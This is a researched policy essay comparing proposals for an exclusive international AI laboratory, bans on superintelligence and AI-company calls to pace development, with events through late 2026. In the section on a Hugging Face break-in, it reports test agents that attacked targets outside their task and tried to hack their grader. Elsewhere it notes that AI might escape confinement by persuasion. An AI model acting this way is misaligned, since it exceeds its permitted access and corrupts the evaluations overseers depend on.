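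Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research* (2024), argues that a "CERN for AI" is "unlikely to work in practice" because CERN came out of unusual historical conditions and particle physics differs from AI as a field of research. Frazier considers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change more feasible. The proposal Frazier criticises would bring experts together to study advanced AI, without stopping companies from building it. Most of the doubts apply more strongly to MAGIC, which would need a ban as well as a laboratory. Recruitment might be an exception, because researchers who wanted to do frontier work would have nowhere else to do it.

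Supporters of joint laboratories point to their independence. Chatham House argues that CERN is better protected from political pressure than even a national laboratory could be, because its founding convention gives it legal privileges and immunities and governments fund it directly. That independence would not speed up a joint laboratory's decisions, however.

The number of secrets at risk depends partly on what the laboratory does. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a RAND survey of possible institutions, describes proposals for a "CERN for AI" that member states would fund jointly and that could operate cutting-edge systems. It does not assess how well such a body would keep secrets. A body that runs AI systems for its members needs more staff and more outside connections than one that studies them in isolation. MAGIC would be isolated at first,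 but it would need both if it later supplied general-purpose AI to its members.

Government involvement could make model weights harder to steal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which is about a possible US government project, cites a RAND report that found preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government help. An international project could ask its members for that help, whereas private companies may not get enough of it.

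The governments best able to protect a single project would also be those best able to steal from it, and they might have their own citizens working inside. A single project would also be a more attractive target, and Forethought warns that it could provoke earlier and more serious attacks, before its defences were ready. It would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, but if it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the several projects it replaced.

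A compute limit would do more to contain a leak of MAGIC's training methods than a leak of a finished model. A state that stole the methods would still need a large supply of chips to use them, and other members could look for those chips. Running a stolen model would take far fewer chips than training one, so the training ban would give MAGIC's most valuable asset, the finished model, the least protection.

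Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that including more countries makes secrets harder to keep, so they propose a broad ban and a small research staff. They would select researchers for expertise, check them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and represent as many countries as possible. A country able to build AGI itself might still have given up its own programme in exchange for the products of a laboratory it could not enter.

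Excluding most members also makes concentrated power harder to check. A compromise would let inspectors from excluded states examine the laboratory's computer use and safety tests without seeing its training methods. The inspectors would still be a security risk, but they would learn less than the staff, so the risk would be much smaller than if their states had a full share in the research. Problems of speed and secrecy make an open and equal consortium of nearly 200 countries very hard to defend, but they do not rule out every exclusive project.

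### The premise is wrong

Other critics dispute that restricting AI makes people safer. In October 2023, the month the MAGIC paper appeared, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, argued for openness in its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The 1,821 signatories include Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral; the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa; and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. Meta and Mistral had commercial reasons to defend openness because they released models for others to download, but many signatories were academics and campaigners.

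The signatories accepted that people can misuse openly available models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight, proprietary control was the only way to prevent society-wide harm. They also feared that rushing into the wrong regulation would concentrate power and damage competition.

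The statement's argument for scrutiny also applies to MAGIC, which would control AI very tightly and keep outside researchers from examining its most advanced work. However, the statement does not mention any international project, and a public consortium would not be proprietary in the ordinary sense. MAGIC could meet part of the concern by giving vetted outsiders access to its models without publishing the weights. That would not satisfy someone who wants new developers to be able to enter the field, which MAGIC is meant to prevent. The signatories disagreed about how open-source AI should be managed, so some of them may accept some limits on frontier training.

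In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions take a long time to adopt new methods. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

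Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on releasing model weights. They don't discuss an international monopoly, but MAGIC would be an extreme case of what they oppose. They consider nonproliferation infeasible because many organisations have published their methods in full and well-funded companies and states can easily afford to train leading models. As training becomes cheaper, governments would have to watch more people.

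If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 10<sup>21</sup> within ten years to keep restricting that ability. Ten chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could then cross the limit in a little over a day. Crossing the original limit in the same time would have taken ten thousand chips. Inspectors who began by checking large data centres would have to look for hardware small enough to fit in a cupboard. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect the limit to fall, but they do not explain how it would be enforced once it had fallen that far.

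Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what happens when nonproliferation fails. If many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leak of model weights or a failure of safety techniques would especially harm a society that had relied on keeping AI in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

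The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, argues that nuclear controls were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI, it argues, has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Rival states can match the leading models within months, and freely downloadable models are also only months behind. Restricting access might help in the short run, but a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo that benefit. The alternatives it proposes include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their software.

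Supporters of MAGIC would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan regard existing export controls as modest measures that do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. But those controls operate while leading companies keep training larger models, selling access to them and sometimes publishing the weights. Under a global cap, followers would face the same ban as leaders and would have no newer public models to learn from. The gap of a few months between leaders and followers is therefore not a good estimate of how long a full ban would last, though it does show how much governments would have to stop, including releases and sales they now permit.

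The argument about slow adoption is less useful against fears of losing control. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for companies to reorganise around AI. An AI system acting against its makers' wishes might not have to wait either. Their reassurance therefore depends on their separate belief that people can control such systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to their first essay, objects to this optimism and suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. It describes progress on governance and on aligning AI with human intentions as urgent. Someone could agree with these points and still doubt that one laboratory should have a monopoly.

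If a worldwide ban cannot be enforced, neither an exclusive project nor a prohibition treaty can work, whatever the project's voting rules or security. Anyone who fears superintelligence but shares these doubts about enforcement therefore needs another approach, such as deterrence between rival states. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, a ban might be possible, but it would have large drawbacks and little benefit, and redesigning the consortium would not change that.

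Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are uncertain and that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. An exclusive project meets that standard poorly, because its monopoly would be harmful in the future they expect. Most of their own proposals are compatible with MAGIC, since a government could support it while also funding early-warning systems or better cyber defences. The main conflict with MAGIC is over open model releases and greater competition, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government cannot recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

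## Later blueprints and who endorsed them

By the end of 2023, MAGIC had a published design and a companion treaty, but no government had adopted either. Other authors have since written plans to address the same danger. These plans differ most on whether states would build advanced AI together and whether a treaty would stop everyone else from building it, both of which an exclusive project needs.

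### Laboratories with a ceiling

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review from March 2025, describes two other plans in which only an international laboratory could develop AI beyond a certain limit. Tolga Bilge, who led the October 2023 letter, drafted one of them. It would give a Joint AI Safety Laboratory the sole right to train models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of MAGIC's limit. It would also bar everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. OpenAI probably used slightly less than that to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023, so the laboratory could have rebuilt GPT-4 but not trained a model with much more compute.

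Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote the other plan, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, in 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They sort AI by risk instead of by computation. Countries would need no common rules for low-risk AI and would license higher-risk AI under shared standards. Very high-risk AI could be developed and run only inside an international joint laboratory. Nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

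In this design, an agency separate from the laboratory could set the standards and monitor how countries applied them. That avoids a conflict of interest in Miotti's *Taking control*, which let MAGIC set the limits on everyone else. The design's weak point is that somebody has to decide which tier a system belongs to before anyone has built it.

A ceiling partly answers the objection that an exempt laboratory is as dangerous as any other, since the laboratory is not allowed to build the systems that people fear most. But this also prevents it from building those systems for the world's benefit unless its members agree to raise the ceiling.

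Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors, who wrote the review, recommended none of the three designs. Their own proposed treaty would keep the companies in business and let developers train above a compute threshold if they submitted to audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable.

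### A Narrow Path

In October 2024 Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path* through ControlAI, the non-profit that Miotti founded and runs. The plan assumes that AI could cause human extinction and proposes ways to prevent that for at least 20 years. In the first phase, countries would pass laws and create institutions to stop the development of AI that nobody can control. The next phase would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures. Humanity would wait until the last phase to lay the scientific foundations for very powerful AI under human control.

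*A Narrow Path* proposes an international laboratory called GUARD. One reader on the forum LessWrong described the core idea as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with more attention to international stability and "a ban on competitors". Such a ban would give GUARD a monopoly. But the plan's opening phase is meant to stop anyone, presumably including GUARD, from developing superintelligence for 20 years, so its monopoly would then cover only advanced AI that falls short of superintelligence.

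The laboratory is also much less prominent than MAGIC was in 2023. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* mentions an "international AI oversight system" but not a laboratory. One reader on LessWrong called that summary essentially right. The reader was endorsing a long ban followed by international oversight, so the comment is weak evidence of their view on GUARD.

*A Narrow Path* sets out voting rules, which the MAGIC paper lacked. Major member states and supranational organisations would have permanent seats on an Executive Board, each with a veto, and a wider Council would elect the Board's other members by a two-thirds majority. This structure is based on the UN Security Council.

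An audience member objected to the vetoes at a webinar in November 2024, where Miotti was a panellist. The chair, David Wood, later published the audience's questions and some answers in *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024). The questioner feared that vetoes would make wide compliance impossible and push all other states to the economic margins, and blamed the veto for the failure in 1946 of the Baruch Plan and its Soviet counterpart, the Gromyko Plan.

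Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that states would agree to a treaty much faster if it kept the vetoes. He suggested a quick first treaty for the opening phase and a stronger one later. There is some historical support for his view, because the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan's proposal to remove the veto over punishing violators. But a veto would also let a major power protect itself after breaking the rules, so the first treaty would be weakest against the states most able to build superintelligence.

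Another questioner wanted governments to deal with concentrated power and loss of control at the same time. Whitfield agreed that the work could overlap but thought the pause had to come first. He endorsed the order of the phases, calling the basic concept sound.

Wood was more sceptical of secure laboratories. He wrote that supposedly biosecure laboratories have a long history of leaks, and that some AI systems may be powerful enough to escape any confinement, by persuading people or by physical means. He would rather forbid certain experiments until it was clear they would be safe. Critics had made a similar objection to MAGIC, but Wood made it while defending much of the plan.

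Readers on LessWrong mostly criticised parts of the plan other than its ban on competitors. One thought a rule against AI systems improving other AI systems would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. Another pointed out that rules aimed at large data centres do not easily block progress in algorithms. The reader who noticed the ban did not object to it, and suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions like a company, which might make the industry more willing to accept the plan. This would also give GUARD, the only permitted developer, a commercial reason to move quickly.

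### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, a much shorter text that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, drew by far the most supporters. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year, according to Scher and colleagues.

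The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among them. Miotti (2026) names three political figures to show how broad the coalition was in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*: Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Signing the statement does not endorse a joint project, because the text does not specify who may build superintelligence once both conditions are met. Until then, the prohibition would apply to an international laboratory as well as to companies. Someone who hopes that OpenAI will one day build superintelligence safely can sign it, as can someone who expects that the conditions will never be met and welcomes that.

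A supporter of MAGIC could also sign the statement, as long as the consortium waited until scientists in general agreed and the public consented. The 2023 paper required less, because it did not rule out the consortium approving its own proof of safety.

The signatures are evidence of support for the ban in the exclusive design, but only for AI far beyond human ability. They don't show what the signatories think of the design's multinational laboratory. Some of them, quite likely including Bannon, would probably not have signed if the statement had also proposed one.

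### A halt that might end in a joint project

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2025 they published a detailed agreement to show what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice.

Nobody could train a model using more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same figure as in the MAGIC paper, and nobody would be exempt. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and others could join later.

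Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, including work on better training algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would need 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without permission. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the limit as algorithms improved, but Scher and colleagues want to stop the improvement, although they admit that doing so is normally a bad idea.

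They list a joint global project among the strategies others have proposed for avoiding a race, and they reject it, along with licensing and racing ahead of opponents. Their reason is that nobody, including a regulator or an international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

Scher and colleagues return to the idea of a joint project when they discuss how the agreement might end. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might want to see a field of alignment research with years of successes, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". They leave the details open and think the halt could last for decades.

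"Globally monitored" is also weaker than "internationally owned". An American company monitored by Chinese and European inspectors would satisfy the wording. So would several such companies, if governments approved one first and the rest later. MAGIC could follow the halt, but the agreement doesn't guarantee it.

The paper thanks ten people for comments, including Nate Soares, the institute's president, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse its views. The people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence did not endorse the agreement either, and many of them might object to a ban on research or to inspectors for half a million dollars' worth of chips. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building.

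The related *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, would allow some AI work far short of superintelligence under international supervision. Only countries that joined the treaty could do this work or own the chips for it. Because the treaty could include many builders, it is closer to a club of countries than to a single laboratory.

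### A joint builder with no ban

By contrast, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, proposes that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, build frontier models together. Its first author is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not the David Abecassis who worked on the Scher agreement.

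Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country that relies on American or Chinese AI can lose its access or have its data misused, while a country that avoids foreign AI falls behind. They think few countries could escape this choice alone, because the projected cost of a leading training run rises from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. They compare four strategies: importing closed models, adopting freely available ones, backing national champions, and forming a partnership. They conclude that only the partnership offers both frontier models and independence at an affordable price.

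They would start far behind the United States and China in computing power. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips and China had 231,000, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The blueprint relies on facilities that Europe has yet to build, including five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each, planned for 2027. It also relies on AI researchers. Of the 100 most cited, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

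This is a joint project with a shared builder, and some of its language resembles MAGIC's, including a comparison with CERN. But the partnership's purpose is to compete with American and Chinese developers, which only makes sense if those developers keep going. The argument for a single builder implies that another competitor at the frontier would make the race worse. Abecassis and colleagues see the partnership's models partly as "valuable cards" for later negotiations, so the project could conceivably help its members obtain a treaty, but they would go ahead without waiting for one.

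The blueprint's clearest endorsers are its 29 authors. They include Bengio; Holger Hoos, one of the scientists pressing for a project closely modelled on the original CERN; Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute; and K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. None of them lists a current government post.

Within about a month, Bengio signed a statement for a prohibition on superintelligence and co-wrote a plan for a joint project that would build frontier models in competition with others. Neither text gives anybody a monopoly, so together they do not show that he favours an exclusive international project, though a loose count of supporters might include him.

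The two positions are compatible while frontier models remain well below superintelligence. They could conflict later, because the blueprint predicts that AI at or above human level will speed up the partnership's progress.

### MacAskill's allied monopoly

In a January 2026 paper, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, also proposed a monopoly, but with different members. He would model the project on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners set up a global satellite network in the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

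He compares this project with three alternatives. A project run by the US government alone would be less bureaucratic and might keep its secrets better, but it would be less legitimate and would leave one country in control of superintelligence. Regulated private companies would spread power and innovate more, but they would also race each other and find it harder than a monopoly to slow down at a dangerous moment.

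The third alternative, a project led by the UN, is the closest of the three to MAGIC. MacAskill grants that it would be more legitimate than his own proposal and more likely to include China. He prefers an allied project because it is more feasible, needs fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and is less likely to get stuck in the Security Council.

Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the consent of at least five partners, and any four could block a major decision.

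The vote count on its own would be a much weaker check. MacAskill reserves 23 per cent of the shares for later investors, including companies, but companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of them, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, just over two thirds of the votes. Only the founders' consent and some physical safeguards would then restrain it. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, each founder's leaders could shut down the data centres, and the model weights would be encrypted so that no government could use them alone.

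In his summary, MacAskill says that members would stop all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty allows exceptions. A member could train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times MAGIC's and about fifty times the computation used to train GPT-4. The monopoly would mainly apply to the step that MacAskill considers most dangerous, where AI begins to improve AI very quickly.

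The US government would have to want such a project. MacAskill thinks its partners could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. He admits that such threats are very unlikely today. They would be more believable if leaders expected AI to improve explosively, but he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a change on the scale of electricity.

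No outside supporters signed the paper. MacAskill calls an international project the most desirable feasible option but says he is not confident, and he published the paper as work in progress on a subject he did not plan to pursue. He shares the worry about concentrated power that made Forethought lean against a merged Western project in 2024, and he relies on the other governments to limit that concentration.

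### The case against making a project the exit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, Lennart Finke takes up the condition that Scher and colleagues left open. He imagines that NATO's members and China have capped the computation used to train AI, and asks what should have to happen before they raise the cap. One possible condition is the creation of an exclusive global project, with everyone else still restricted.

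Finke sees advantages in a single project. It could spend more on safety without losing to a rival, more people could have a say in how AI develops, and governments could keep restrictions on the project itself. But its existence would not show that AI had become safer. The project would still have to work out when it could go further, although under much better conditions.

His other objections are political. A global project might need more coordination than states have ever achieved, and few governments would work towards a project that, if it succeeded, could become powerful relative to any one of them. If a treaty made such a project the condition for relaxing the limits, the condition might never be met, and a temporary ban would become permanent. Requiring a particular country to take part would also give it great influence over how long the ban lasted. A state that was behind in AI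 and liked the ban could prolong it by staying out.

Finke rates each possible condition on four measures. The global project scores well on verifiability, because everyone can see whether it exists, and moderately on how accurately it reflects the danger. It scores badly on precedent and on preserving states' sovereignty, the measure he considers most important after accuracy. Waiting for a period without AI-related incidents scores at least as well on every measure, even though he considers their absence weak evidence of safety.

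He recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the ban. If governments could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the ban by two years or let it end. Any government could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. States are more likely to sign an agreement they can leave, and none of the comparable treaties that Finke surveyed specifies criteria for ending the treaty altogether. But a deadlock could leave companies free to resume the banned work without any agreed conditions, which Scher and colleagues wanted to prevent with an open-ended halt.

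In another plan from July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

### Was exclusivity kept, postponed or dropped?

| Plan | Joint builder | Who may not build | Exclusive project |
|---|---|---|---|
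| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, 2024 | Yes, for very high-risk AI | Everyone else at that level; everyone where the risk is extreme | Kept |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | Yes | GUARD's competitors; everyone in the case of superintelligence | Kept, but less prominent |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety*, March 2025 | No | Developers whose risks are unacceptable | Absent |
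| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Possibly, when the halt ends | Everyone above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Postponed, perhaps for decades |
| Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 | Yes | Nobody | Absent |
| Forethought, January 2026 | Yes | Members without approval; outsiders who build lose AI-related trade | Kept, with exceptions |
| Miotti, June 2026 | No | Everyone in the case of superintelligence | Dropped |
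| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, July 2026 | Not required | Everyone above a limit, for about five years | Rejected as a condition |

The dates don't show a steady retreat from the idea, since MacAskill's proposal for a monopoly is newer than several plans without one. Counting the proposals would also prove little, because these are a handful of prominent ones by people who often comment on one another's drafts.

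Their authors' beliefs explain the pattern better than their publication dates do. Scher and colleagues think that nobody will be able to build superintelligence safely for a long time, so they see no use until then for a laboratory with permission to try. MacAskill thinks that AGI may come soon and that someone will have to manage its arrival, so he wants a builder with as large a lead as possible, even if that means AGI arrives earlier. Abecassis and colleagues see a more pressing danger in other countries owning the technology. Someone who changed their mind about how hard it is to control AI could switch between these plans without changing their opinion of international institutions.

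Tens of thousands of people signed a call for a prohibition that does not propose an international project to build AGI, while the plans that do propose one have little named support beyond their own authors. This is weak evidence that such a project is unpopular, because the Future of Life Institute was collecting signatures and the plans' authors generally were not.

### Miotti's route to prohibition

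The laboratory was central to Miotti's proposals in 2023, but he has since dropped it. In October 2023 he wanted MAGIC set up within a year. His draft treaty of that November left the consortium out but provided for an agency that might one day build superintelligence, and *A Narrow Path* proposed GUARD. By February 2026 he was arguing for a global ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower people, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026).

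In June, Miotti set out how the ban would work in the online magazine Persuasion. He calls an international prohibition "the only solution". Under his plan, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an agreement to prevent it everywhere. Countries in the agreement would monitor the few companies that make advanced chips and the data centres that satellites can see. They would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence.

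The essay does not propose an international laboratory, and its reasoning is hard to reconcile with one. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing superintelligence. The same would be true of a consortium of countries. He also says that no technical solution for keeping people in control of such systems is in sight, whereas in 2023 he and his co-authors hoped that MAGIC's own scientists would find one.

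The essay does not mention MAGIC or explain the change, which could reflect pessimism about the science or the needs of a campaign. ControlAI was by then seeking support from legislators in several countries, and it is easier to ask a politician to oppose superintelligence than to support a multinational laboratory with a secret research programme and disputed voting rules.

In September 2026 Miotti made the demand in TIME, which had published his case for MAGIC three years earlier. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Two weeks before, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) had reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI.

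The ban has lost its exemption and become narrower. The 2023 compute limit would have stopped companies from training another model on the scale of GPT-4. The June essay addresses systems that are vastly more capable than people and able to overpower a country's security institutions, and it proposes no compute limit. Companies could keep building AGI until one of their systems approached a threshold that legislators have not yet set.

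## What the heads of the leading AI companies have said

An exclusive project would most affect the companies already building frontier AI, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and their competitors would have to join it or give up their most advanced work. Since 2023, the heads of these companies have discussed international laboratories, inspectors and limits on the pace of AI development, and by late 2026 several of them wanted some way to slow down. They have mostly asked for arrangements that let several companies keep building.

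### OpenAI's two options of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever set out their first ideas in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), five months before the MAGIC paper. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate so that superintelligence would be safe and society could adjust to it, and they gave two examples of how. Major governments could set up a project that "many current efforts become part of", or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement.

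The first option would bring many AI efforts into a joint project but, as written, would not ban work outside it. The proposal does not say what would happen to a company that declined to join. It also calls for an international authority like the IAEA to inspect any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power.

The second option needs only an oversight body. Suppose someone could score capability on a single scale and the limit was 20 per cent a year. If the best system scored 100, no company could exceed 120 the next year or 144 the year after, however many chips it bought. Companies that were behind could still catch up, but the leaders would have less reason to cut corners on safety. This would weaken the race argument for a single builder, because the limit would address part of the same problem. But OpenAI did not suggest a scale, and the limit would mean little without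 one.

Altman and his co-authors argued against stopping the development of superintelligence altogether. They thought that because its benefits were so large, its cost was falling and the number of builders was growing, stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" that might still fail. They were discussing a halt with no exemptions, but MAGIC would need almost as much surveillance, since it would ban development everywhere except at one laboratory.

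Inspectors would have to find every large project too, and the authors hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make that possible. But a ban is harder to enforce than inspections, even if governments use the same methods to find the data centres, because a company under a ban has to stop or hide, while one that passes an inspection can carry on.

By June 2026 OpenAI expected AI systems might do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, and it wanted to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Under MAGIC, the consortium would decide when the public got such systems, and no company could build its own. That month OpenAI also called for an international oversight body that could inspect companies and slow their frontier work.

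### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the grader evaluating them.

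Nobody was hurt in the break-in, and the economic damage was small. But Amodei worries about a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities. He thinks that in six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also refuses to treat the break-in as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

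Both sides of the argument about an exempt laboratory could cite this incident. The agents broke out during a test, and testing new systems is a large part of what MAGIC would do, so a consortium could have had the same accident. But a facility with no outside connections would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face for as long as the isolation held.

OpenAI changed its policy in the following weeks. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. That month, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models to review safety and security. The company has stressed that pacing its development does not mean pausing all research, training or products.

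Besides the break-in, the companies faced pressure from current and former employees. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Noah Smith, 2026) reproduces Coxon's post of 9 September, which had 170 million views.

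Amodei published his essay within days of that post. He says he wants to slow down because of the break-in and because AI progress has accelerated sharply since the summer, as AI increasingly helped to build its successors. The resignation could still have affected the timing, since he had little reason to acknowledge the influence of a former employee's attack on the company. OpenAI's reasons are harder to judge, since almost any company would review its security after an incident like this.

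### OpenAI's proposals in the autumn of 2026

Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, reportedly at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), he told the Council that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. MAGIC has a similar rule, to stop whenever it cannot prove its systems safe. Altman's rule would apply to every developer, whereas MAGIC's would apply to one laboratory after the others had closed their frontier programmes.

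Altman asked for common national and international standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. OpenAI had published a paper on such standards that week. He also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments and technical experts. These are jobs for an oversight body, or for national regulators who cooperate closely.

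Some of what Altman said would fit a multinational project. He said that the concentration of power was one of his two main fears, and that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. A consortium of many countries could claim to solve both problems. But he also said that standards should not lock in incumbents and should support both open and closed developers. A treaty that gives one laboratory a permanent monopoly cannot meet that condition. Altman was probably answering the common complaint that large companies want rules that keep out small ones, so his remark about standards is weak evidence of what he thinks about MAGIC.

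*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more ambitious proposal that Altman and Brockman made on 30 November. Frontier companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman added that they would choose not to build superintelligence if it meant giving up human control of the future.

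This brings back the 2023 speed limit in a different form. The earlier version would have allowed a fixed amount of improvement each year, while the new one makes improvement depend on evidence of safety. If safety research made no progress for five years, developers could keep improving their systems under the first rule but would have to wait at the next threshold under the second.

The new version is also weaker because it is a voluntary agreement among companies, with no oversight body. In 2023 OpenAI wanted an international organisation to back the limit, but in November 2026 it proposed no enforcement, first threshold or timetable and did not mention governments. OpenAI has revived the option that would leave it an independent company, but not the joint government project, which is absent from both this post and the proposals that Altman took to the Security Council.

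### How to measure a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed a scale, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, the perplexity is (p<sub>1</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely pieces. At one in five, the perplexity is 5. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

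Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not measure the gains a model makes when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Faisal adds that OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

A perplexity limit could also miss some dangerous improvements. For example, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, could make a model much better at hacking while barely changing how well it predicts text.

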